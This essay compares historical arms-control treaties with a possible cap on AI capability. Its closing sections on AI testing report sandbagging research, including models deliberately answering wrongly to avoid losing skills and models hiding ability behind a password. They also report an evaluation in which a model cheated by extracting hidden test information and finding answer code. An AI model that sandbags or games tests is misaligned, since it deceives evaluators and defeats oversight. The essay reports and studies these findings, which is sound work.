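A country that caps its AI alone eventually loses its lead, so supporters of a cap often want rivals to accept the same one. From 1922 to 1936, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted shared limits on the size of their warships and the guns they carried. Limiting the characteristics of weapons is called qualitative arms control, though the naval treaties also limited numbers. *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (Kaufman 1990) treats these agreements as the first extended American effort to limit arms.

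### The limits

Diplomats signed the first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre (barrel width) of 16 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about (16/14)³ ≈ 1.5 times as much as a 14-inch one. Cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that scout and protect trade, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches.

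The treaty also limited each country's total battleship tonnage. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. At the maximum size allowed per ship, that would mean 15 battleships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of them could start building a new battleship for ten years. Two later treaties signed in London changed the limits.

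| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest battleship | 35,000 tons | Unchanged | 35,000 tons |
| Largest battleship gun | 16 inches | Unchanged | 14 inches, or 16 if a Washington power refused |
| Largest new cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Unchanged | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Limits on numbers | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Also cruisers, destroyers and submarines, for three powers | No totals |

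The 1922 limit of 35,000 tons per battleship was close to the size of the largest ships any power already had. Of the battleships the treaty let the powers keep, only Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, exceeded it. The powers scrapped many older ships and abandoned larger ones they had begun, but none had to return to an earlier standard. Capping AI at human level would require giving up more, because frontier systems already exceed most people in several fields. The naval record is better evidence about freezing quality near the frontier than about reducing it.

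### Why the navies agreed

Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to the limits mainly to save money. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study of the agreements between the wars, explains that Britain had just paid for a very expensive war and that Japan lacked the resources for an arms race with the other two. The United States could have outbuilt both, but neither its leaders nor its voters wanted to pay for it.

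The powers had also settled their main quarrels, at least for a time, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the World Wars 1919-1939*. Britain and Japan gave up an alliance that had worried the Americans and got a four-power pact in return, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan feel safer.

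Japan still disliked its share, because its navy wanted 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage and the American negotiators offered 60. The difference mattered because, under Lanchester's square law, if ships are equally good, a fleet with 70 per cent of its opponent's numbers has 49 per cent of its strength, and a fleet with 60 per cent has only 36 per cent. American codebreakers led by Herbert Yardley were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and learned that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if pressed, so the Americans held firm.

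Some Japanese officers nevertheless thought the treaty was good for Japan, since a country that expects to fall behind gains from a limit on the leader. The encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes one of them, Isoroku Yamamoto, who thought Japan could never win a building race with America and called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties."

The powers could also watch one another's shipbuilding. A battleship is hard to hide and takes years to build. The treaty let a navy replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building the replacement after 17, allowing about three years for construction. Each power had to tell the others when it laid a keel, the first piece of a hull, and give the ship's dimensions. The 1968 study found no sign that negotiators considered an inspection agency. Governments apparently planned to rely on their naval attachés, officers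 posted to embassies, who rarely complained that they lacked information.

### Competition moves to what the rules leave free

France had demanded twice the battleship tonnage it eventually accepted, and the other powers won it over partly with concessions on cruisers and submarines. The Washington treaty therefore limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could have. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the size limit, which became known as treaty cruisers. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the text of the 1930 agreement, lists fifteen planned US cruisers with 8-inch guns and a combined 150,000 tons, or 10,000 tons each, which was the Washington limit.

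The 1930 treaty closed this gap by allowing the United States 18 such cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Competition then moved to cruisers with smaller guns. Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre that the new limit on numbers did not cover, and the United States built cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan designed the *Mogami* turrets so that it could later replace them with 8-inch ones. The design prepared Japan for breakout, a quick or secret move past a limit before others can respond, though Japan replaced the turrets only in 1939, after it had left the treaties. An AI developer could prepare in the same way by having its system pass a test of ability with little thinking time, then allowing it more later.

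Aircraft carriers went through a similar cycle. The Washington treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to fall below that size. The 1930 treaty extended the definition to any carrier, "whatever its displacement". It also exempted warships of 600 tons or less. Japan built new torpedo boats within that limit and armed them so heavily that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of her crew. Designers may sacrifice safety to get more performance out of a fixed allowance.

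Other gains were less dangerous. Britain was allowed to build two battleships, the *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and put all nine of each ship's 16-inch guns in front of the bridge so that a shorter part of the hull needed thick armour. The rules also left fuel out of a ship's weight, so a navy that needed long range could add fuel without using up its allowance.

A limit on tonnage resembles a cap on AI inputs, because in both cases builders learn to get more from the same amount. The naval treaties limited battleships more effectively than they would have limited a faster-moving technology, because even a well-designed 35,000-ton ship was much like any other of that size.

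### Germany's pocket battleships

The Versailles treaty of 1919 limited Germany's new battleships to 10,000 tons. The victors expected slow ships that could do little more than defend the coast. Germany instead built the *Deutschland*, launched in 1931, with six 11-inch guns. Her designers saved weight by welding much of the hull, and used diesel engines to give her a long range. She was faster than nearly every battleship, and her shells were roughly (11/8)³ ≈ 2.6 times as heavy as the 8-inch shells of cruisers built to the Washington treaty's limits. Journalists called her and her two sisters pocket battleships.

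Under the Washington rules, any warship with guns above 8 inches counted as a battleship, so a signatory that built one would have used up part of its battleship allowance. Germany had not signed, so it gave up nothing by building such a ship. France responded with the 26,500-ton *Dunkerque*, and Italy responded to France with battleships that were nominally at the 35,000-ton limit but actually above it.

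The 1936 treaty banned new battleships below 17,500 tons until 1943, which ruled out copies of the German design. Negotiators had found that a minimum size could be useful as well as a maximum, because it separated two kinds of ship that had different rules. A cap on AI that treated narrow and general systems differently would have a similar problem with systems built to fall between the two.

### Which weapons are offensive?

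In February 1932 about 60 countries met in Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference. Many delegates wanted to ban the weapons most useful for attack and keep those useful for defence, to make every country harder to invade. They asked expert committees to decide which weapons were offensive, but the committees could not agree.

The British and American delegates defended the battleship and wanted to abolish the submarine. France, Japan and several countries with small navies considered the submarine defensive, because a weak navy could use it to keep a strong one away from its coast. Germany argued that the weapons Versailles had forbidden it, such as tanks and heavy guns, were offensive because they had been forbidden, so everyone else should give them up too. The experts tended to classify weapons according to what their own forces owned or lacked. Germany left in October 1933, and the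 conference ended without a treaty.

The dispute returned in the naval talks before 1936. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, one draft would have let Britain build six battleships and Japan two, but allowed Japan 60,000 tons of submarines and Britain 17,500. By Japan's definitions, Britain would have led in offensive ships and Japan in defensive ones.

The naval powers avoided some of this trouble by limiting things they could measure, such as tonnage and gun calibre. People who want to limit only the dangerous abilities of AI face the same problem as the experts at Geneva. A system that finds security flaws can serve attackers or defenders, and a country would probably call it defensive in its own hands and offensive in a rival's.

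### How much did they cheat?

An attaché can count a ship's guns from the quay, but he can't weigh her. He can estimate her weight from her dimensions:

tons = length × width × draught × c / 35

where the measurements are in feet, the draught is how deep the hull sits in the water, c is the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills, and 35 is the number of cubic feet in a ton of seawater. A battleship 800 feet long and 108 feet wide that fills 55 per cent of the box weighs about 35,300 tons if her draught is 26 feet and about 40,700 if it is 30. An observer can check the length and width from a photograph. The draught changes with the load, and the treaty weight assumed a ship without fuel, so he would seldom see her in that condition. A government could hide more than 5,000 tons by understating the draught by four feet.

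Germany declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced about 41,700. Italy declared the same figure for its *Littorio* class, which exceeded 40,000 tons. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over their limit.

Historians disagree about how much the signatories cheated. The 1968 study concluded that they appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, and that evidence did not support the charge at the Nuremberg trials that Germany had built oversized battleships. Baird Maritime's *Book Review* of Robert Stern's *The Battleship Holiday* reports that every navy bent the rules to some degree. The ships' true tonnages support the later view, at least for Germany and Italy. But *Bismarck* was only 19 per cent too heavy, an excess small enough for rivals to survive. Rivals can photograph a warship's hull, which limits how much its builder can cheat, but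 they have no comparable way to see an AI developer's work.

The 1968 study also found that countries broke imposed treaties more often than negotiated ones. Germany evaded the Versailles limits even though the Allies sent commissions to inspect its disarmament. The naval treaties had no inspectors but fewer violations. The Allies sent inspectors to the country with the most reason to cheat, so this comparison doesn't show that inspection is useless.

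Mistaken suspicion also did harm. American officers came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it governed. According to the 1968 study, Japanese records did not support this, but few outsiders could visit the islands to check. The belief persuaded Americans that Japan would break any promise it made.

### Japan leaves, and the limits rise

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits expired on 31 December 1936. At the next conference in London, Japanese delegates refused to discuss anything else until Britain and the United States agreed that Japan could have a navy as large as each of theirs. Both countries rejected this, and Japan walked out.

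Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told the Senate he regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not cut total tonnage (Davis, 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). Italy stayed out because the League of Nations had imposed sanctions on it for invading Abyssinia, but it joined in 1938.

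The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps) required each country to tell the others its building plans every year, and to report each ship's size, speed, engines and guns at least four months before laying the keel. This gave rivals time to respond and made secret building harder for the countries that took part.

The signatories protected themselves against outsiders with an escalator clause. If a country that had not signed built or authorised an oversized ship, any signatory could announce how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. The signatories then had to consult and try to keep the departures small, but after three months each was free to act. The 1930 treaty had a simpler clause, which let Britain, Japan or the United States build more if, for example, France did.

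The gun limit rose first. The treaty set it at 14 inches, but only if all the Washington powers agreed by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates, so the limit went back to 16 inches. Britain had already begun its *King George V* battleships with 14-inch guns and kept that size to avoid delay. The United States started later and gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. A country that complied early was therefore at a disadvantage for the life of those ships.

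Time reported that early in 1938 Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether it was true. Japan would not say. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval officers defended the silence by arguing that a weaker navy needed secrecy, and added that Japan would have to build larger ships if others did. Japan was already building the *Yamato*, which Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, puts at 66,000 tons.

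The signatories had to decide without knowing this. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), a telegram of 8 March, the U.S. State Department told the American embassy in London to invoke the clause but admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" against Japan. The Americans wanted no upper limit. According to another State Department telegram, France had been unable to confirm the rumours and warned of grave consequences for countries that kept to the old limit.

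On 30 June they settled on a limit of 45,000 tons. The British government had wanted a lower one and said it would stay below 40,000 for the time being, according to Hansard (1938). The new limit was still less than 70 per cent of the *Yamato*'s size.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar escalator clause, but the company promises to confirm that the risks have changed before it adjusts its safeguards. The American government acted on a suspicion it could not confirm, which turned out to be an underestimate. A developer that heard rumours of an uncapped rival would have the same reasons to act on them. An escalator clause makes a cap less risky to join, but it also makes the limit depend on the least restrained country outside the agreement.

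### Did the treaties help or harm those who kept them?

StrategyPage's *Book Review* of John Jordan's *Warships After Washington* says that Jordan, unlike many earlier writers, does not think the 1922 treaty was disastrous for any country, because it set a stable ratio among the fleets and avoided a naval race. U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) also presented the treaties as mutually beneficial. The 1922 and 1930 agreements stopped nearly all new battleship building for 15 years, which saved the powers the cost of the ships they would otherwise have built. The exact savings are unknown because the Depression would have forced cuts anyway.

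The complacency that came with the treaties seems to have weakened the countries that complied more than the limits themselves did. Critics of the treaties argue that democracies relaxed while Japan prepared. The United States let its fleet fall below the size the treaties allowed, and public support for disarmament made it hard to start building again. American negotiators therefore could not credibly threaten Japan with a new naval race in 1935. But according to the 1968 study, the gap in the Pacific might have been much wider without limits on Japan.

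Hall is harsher about the 1936 treaty and the agreements that Britain then made with Germany, the Soviet Union and others. He says its safeguards had "loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through" and finds that the agreements did not change anyone's behaviour. To win over the Soviet Union, for instance, Britain exempted the Soviet Far Eastern fleet and allowed 16-inch guns on Soviet battleships, largely because nobody thought the Soviets could build them soon. Hall does see an accidental benefit in an earlier agreement that limited the German navy to 35 per cent of Britain's. Britain knew roughly what to expect, so it may have spent money on aircraft instead of battleships.

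Battleships mattered less than the negotiators had assumed. Aircraft did most of the damage in the Pacific war, and in 1945 American carrier planes sank the *Yamato*, which had never fought another battleship. The Washington treaty had encouraged carriers by letting navies convert hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States turned two of these into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A cap on AI could likewise restrict the abilities that people now think decisive and push investment towards others.

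*Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) distinguishes arms control that helps settle political conflicts from arms control that sets only technical limits. In 1922 the powers limited their warships and also settled disputes over alliances, China and Pacific bases, and the limits held for more than a decade. In 1936 they agreed to limit guns and tonnage and to exchange building data while Japan was seeking an empire, and within two years they were raising the limits. The world had also become more dangerous by then, so the comparison isn't a clean test. But it suggests that for a shared cap on AI to last, the United States and China would need to agree on more than a maximum test score. They would also need to address political issues, such as what each fears the other would do with a more capable system.

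## Which later limits on weapon performance held, and why?

Later arms agreements often limited what a weapon could do, which is closer to a performance cap on AI than the naval tonnage limits were. Cold War negotiators restricted the force of underground nuclear explosions, the targets missile defences could be tested against, and how far missiles could fly. Some of these limits lasted for decades, although the two sides could not always measure performance accurately.

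### A limit on the force of a nuclear test

On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* records that both countries had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade. They did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both claimed to have kept to it since 1976.

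Each country monitored the other from a distance with seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes. At 150 kilotons it was easy to detect an explosion and tell it from an earthquake, according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, but estimating the yield was "remarkably contentious". Seismologists use a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = c + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

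where c depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. American scientists knew c well for their own site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The colder rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits the waves better, so a Soviet test shook distant seismometers more than an American test of the same yield. Anyone who used Nevada's value of c overestimated the Soviet yield. An error of only 0.23 in c makes a 150-kiloton test look like a 300-kiloton one.

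In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct for this difference, and Soviet tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons now complied with the 150-kiloton limit. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the conservative Heritage Foundation therefore accused the administration of changing the calculation to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration later called several Soviet tests likely violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987) replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that such charges came from ignoring the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also found in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the limit.

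Both sides of this argument had political aims. Van der Vink and Paine say that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to keep American testing going, and Paine had advised Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a ban. The geological evidence favours the critics of the cheating charge, but seismometer readings alone could not prove them right as long as the two governments disagreed about c.

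The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that negotiators had drawn up a plan to try both. Each country would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to design and conduct the joint experiment, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September.

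The final rules allowed direct measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By then the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test, and the United States stopped in 1992. The limit had therefore held for 14 years with only disputed seismic estimates to verify it.

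It probably held partly because it cost the two militaries little. A warhead's power to destroy a buried missile silo grows roughly as

yield^(2/3) / (miss distance)²

so halving the miss distance is worth as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Both countries were making their missiles more accurate, and they went on developing new warheads under the limit.

### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because a country that felt safe behind a good defence might be more willing to attack. The original treaty allowed each side two defended areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty also restricted improvements, such as launchers that could fire several interceptors.

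A country could have evaded these limits by making its ordinary anti-aircraft missiles good enough to shoot down nuclear warheads. The treaty therefore banned giving other systems that ability or testing them "in an ABM mode", which roughly meant against long-range missiles or targets that behaved like them. Each side watched the other with its own radars and satellites, which could detect a test but not a missile's ability. In the 1970s the United States complained that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking long-range missiles in flight, and the tracking soon stopped.

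The line became harder to draw in the 1990s, when the United States was developing better defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty allowed. Russia feared that these systems could also stop its long-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*. On 26 September 1997 the two countries and three other former Soviet states signed agreements that used speed to separate the two kinds of defence.

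| Interceptor's top speed | Limits on the target in tests | Does the system comply with the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | No faster than 5 km per second, range no more than 3,500 km | Yes, if its tests respect these limits |
| Above 3 km per second | The same, and no interceptors based in space | Each country decides for itself |

A missile must reach about 5 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres, and about 7 kilometres per second to fly 10,000. The limits on targets therefore stopped a country from practising against anything as fast as an intercontinental missile. Outsiders could track these speeds, so the rule was fairly easy to check. But a defence that works at 5 kilometres per second may also work at 7, and the agreements did not settle whether this was true of the fast interceptors that worried Russia most.

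The 1997 agreements never took effect, because the Clinton administration did not submit them to the Senate. The ABM Treaty had survived a Soviet violation in the 1980s, when American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The treaty ended after the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave, citing the threat of missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had never signed it.

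### Bombers, exported missiles, lasers and germs

The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited the number of long-range bombers and missile launchers. Negotiators argued about whether the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States and should count toward the limit. American analysts had to estimate its range from photographs and observed flights, and they disagreed because range depends on load, speed, altitude and refuelling in the air. The Soviet Union had removed the bomber's refuelling probe but could have refitted it. Leonid Brezhnev promised in writing not to give the Backfire intercontinental range and to build no more than 30 a year. The Americans could check production much more easily than range. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both sides broadly kept to it until 1986.

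Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, agree to restrict exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead might weigh about 500 kilograms. Each government judges its own exports, and a missile can fly further with a lighter load, so governments can disagree about which missiles the limits cover. The export version of Russia's Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 kilometres with a 480-kilogram warhead, just below both limits, while the version Russia keeps for itself flies much further. The regime has slowed the spread of missiles, but drones have spread anyway. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to apply the rule less strictly to slower drones so that it could sell more of them.

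In 1995 governments banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban depends on a laser's purpose, not its power, and governments created no inspectors to enforce it. It has held even though many armies could build such lasers, probably because it still allows lasers that dazzle the enemy temporarily.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments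 learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

### Inspectors may learn too much

The obvious answer to secret cheating is inspection, but countries often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the refusal with a model in which one country might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first country keeps its promise if

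chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

Suppose a secret programme costs 1 unit a year and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 50. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If exposure would end a deal worth 10, the country will keep the deal only if it expects at least a 40 per cent chance of exposure each year. If the weapon is worth 80, the chance has to be at least 70 per cent. Limits on more valuable weapons therefore need closer monitoring.

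If spies and satellites are enough to catch cheating, two countries can make a deal without inspectors. If not, they have to let inspectors in, and what the inspectors see may help an enemy attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to catch cheating but reveals too little to make an attack worthwhile.

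Iraq is their clearest example. After 1991, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. He had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

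The superpowers avoided the problem in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably track these small, mobile missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later proposed monitoring one missile factory with a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the design of the permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership also decided that inspections would do more to embarrass its generals than to weaken its forces.

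The trade-off fits the history of biological weapons too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared inspections would expose secrets from its drug companies and defensive research. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules, but only two major ones in other fields since 1945.

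Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of it, since hostile governments may also arm because they want to win. Their model assumes that a country caught cheating suffers for it, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The INF Treaty gives this some support. Russian tests of banned missiles came to light in 2012, but the United States did not formally accuse Russia until 2014 and did not leave the treaty until 2019.

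### Which bans succeed?

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present. It concludes that a limit's success depends on whether countries want it and can make it work. Governments want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and is not especially useful. Most countries gave up chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but nuclear powers kept them because they are far more effective.

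A limit works best if it is clear, armies can comply with it, rivals can see whether they do, and few countries need to agree. Complete bans on a weapon have usually lasted longer than rules about how to use it. The superpowers' treaties had complicated rules but still worked for decades, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. Countries have broken binding treaties in wartime, and they have kept informal understandings mainly because they feared that rivals would respond in kind.

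These findings are useful but partly circular. Scharre and Lamberth judged both how valuable each weapon was and whether the limits on it succeeded, and it is easy to conclude that a weapon was never very valuable once every army has abandoned it. The Soviet biological programme is harder to reconcile with their findings, because one government valued a supposedly unattractive weapon enough to break the ban on a huge scale.

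### Where AI would sit

| Limit | Could rivals measure it? | Military value of what it ruled out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Roughly, from a distance | Modest, as accuracy replaced force | Held from 1976 |
| Testing other systems in an ABM mode | Fairly well, by watching tests | High if defences worked | Largely held until the treaty ended in 2002 |
| Missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Well, with inspectors | Considerable | Held for about 20 years, then Russia broke it |
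| Backfire bomber's range | Poorly | Considerable | Promise not to extend it, plus a production limit |
| Exports of missiles above 300 km and 500 kg | Partly, as exporters judge for themselves | High for buyers | Slowed missiles more than drones |
| Blinding lasers | Poorly | Low, as dazzling lasers remained legal | Held |
| Biological weapons | Poorly | Disputed | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
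| AI above human level | Poorly from outside | Probably very high in some fields | Untried |

AI is most like biological weapons in how hard it is to measure, and most like missile defence in how valuable it might be. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" bomb can look the same as a "dumb" one, and that a government could update the software as soon as inspectors left. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. The blinding-laser ban shows that a limit can survive with almost no checking, but only where armies lose little by obeying it, and a military that gave up superhuman hacking would lose a great deal.

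*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to limit when the two uses look alike and production is spread through both the army and the economy. Inspectors then need to look closely, and will see many unrelated secrets. Both conditions apply to AI, since the same model can find security flaws for a bank or for an army. An inspector who examined the model closely might also learn how to build it.

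A limit on AI has one advantage over most of these cases because few countries can build frontier systems. An agreement between the United States and China would involve almost as few parties as the superpowers' treaties did, at least until other countries caught up. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting something physical, such as specialised chips or large computing facilities, just as earlier treaties restricted missiles instead of the warheads inside them. That would replace a cap on performance with a cap on inputs, which would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved.

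## Can a cap on what a system can do be checked and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed that no AI system may outperform skilled software engineers, officials would have to turn that rule into a test, run it on systems whose builders may want to deceive them, decide which results count as a breach, and respond to any breach. Scientists monitoring nuclear tests could at least measure a signal that the other side could not switch off, whereas an AI system's ability shows only when someone gets the system to use it.

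### Choosing the tasks and the human baseline

Officials might choose 100 programming problems that each take an engineer about a day, and ban any system that solves more of them than engineers do. If the average engineer solves 60 and the best solves 85, officials must decide which number to use as the cap. They must also decide whether the engineers may use AI tools. If so, the cap rises whenever the tools improve. A programming test doesn't measure other skills, so a system could stay under the cap and still be far better than people at chemistry.

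Chance makes the results less certain. If a system's true success rate is 60 per cent, its score on 100 problems will typically be off by about five points in either direction. To have a four-in-five chance of catching a system whose true rate is 65 per cent, and only a one-in-20 chance of wrongly accusing a compliant one, the officials would need about 580 problems. If three engineers each spent eight hours on every problem to set the baseline, the work would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years for one person. If the problems leaked, developers could train on them, and the officials would have to start again.

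### Getting the best out of a system

Elicitation, which means getting a system's best performance in a test, takes effort. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and a harness, the software that connects it to files and tools, lets it apply the knowledge to a job. If testers use a poor harness, they may certify a system as human-level when its owner could get much better performance from it with a good one.

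What a model can do also depends on how long it thinks. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test reported a score of about 76 per cent at a standard setting and 88 per cent with roughly 172 times as much computing power. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examined similar charts for the earlier model o1 and found it hard to tell whether o1 used its extra computing power any better than brute force would. A regulator with only such charts would struggle to predict how much more a model could do with more computing power.

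Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a system solves a problem with probability q on each independent try, and a computer can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success in k tries is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A system that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on one try has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. It would pass a test that allows one try and sets a limit of 60 per cent, but customers could exceed that limit by running it ten times.

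The owner can also train the system further after it has passed the check. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts, tools and extra training on examples. Most raised test scores by more than training with five times the computing power would have. Extra training on examples typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

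A system can often do more with long thinking times, many attempts or some extra training. A regulator could allow for this by testing under those conditions or by setting the limit well below human level. Either choice would widen the gap between honest developers and uncapped rivals. The regulator would also need to retest after each substantial update, and developers update commercial models often.

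### Hiding ability

Sandbagging means performing below true ability in a test, and either the developer or the system can do it. Developers now want high scores because these attract customers, but under a cap they would want scores below the limit.

Car makers have also had an incentive to cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. An AI regulator could likewise buy access to a model anonymously and compare its ordinary work with its test results. That would not work for a model that its developer uses only internally.

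A model may also hold back without being told to. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave several models arithmetic problems, along with a document saying that high scores would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some of the models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave wrong answers on purpose. The researchers designed the situation to invite this behaviour, so the experiment shows that models can do this but not how often they do.

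Sandbagging is harder to catch when a model knows it is being tested. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, and current auditing methods to work less well.

Testers can sometimes recover an ability that a model hides. Researchers have trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then found that further training on a small number of good answers was often enough to recover the ability without the password. Testers need good answers and access to the model's parameters to do this. If the hidden ability is beyond any human, they may have no good answers, and would need some way to score the model's own attempts.

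### Deciding whether there was a breach

The most revealing test so far is METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

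GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
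|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

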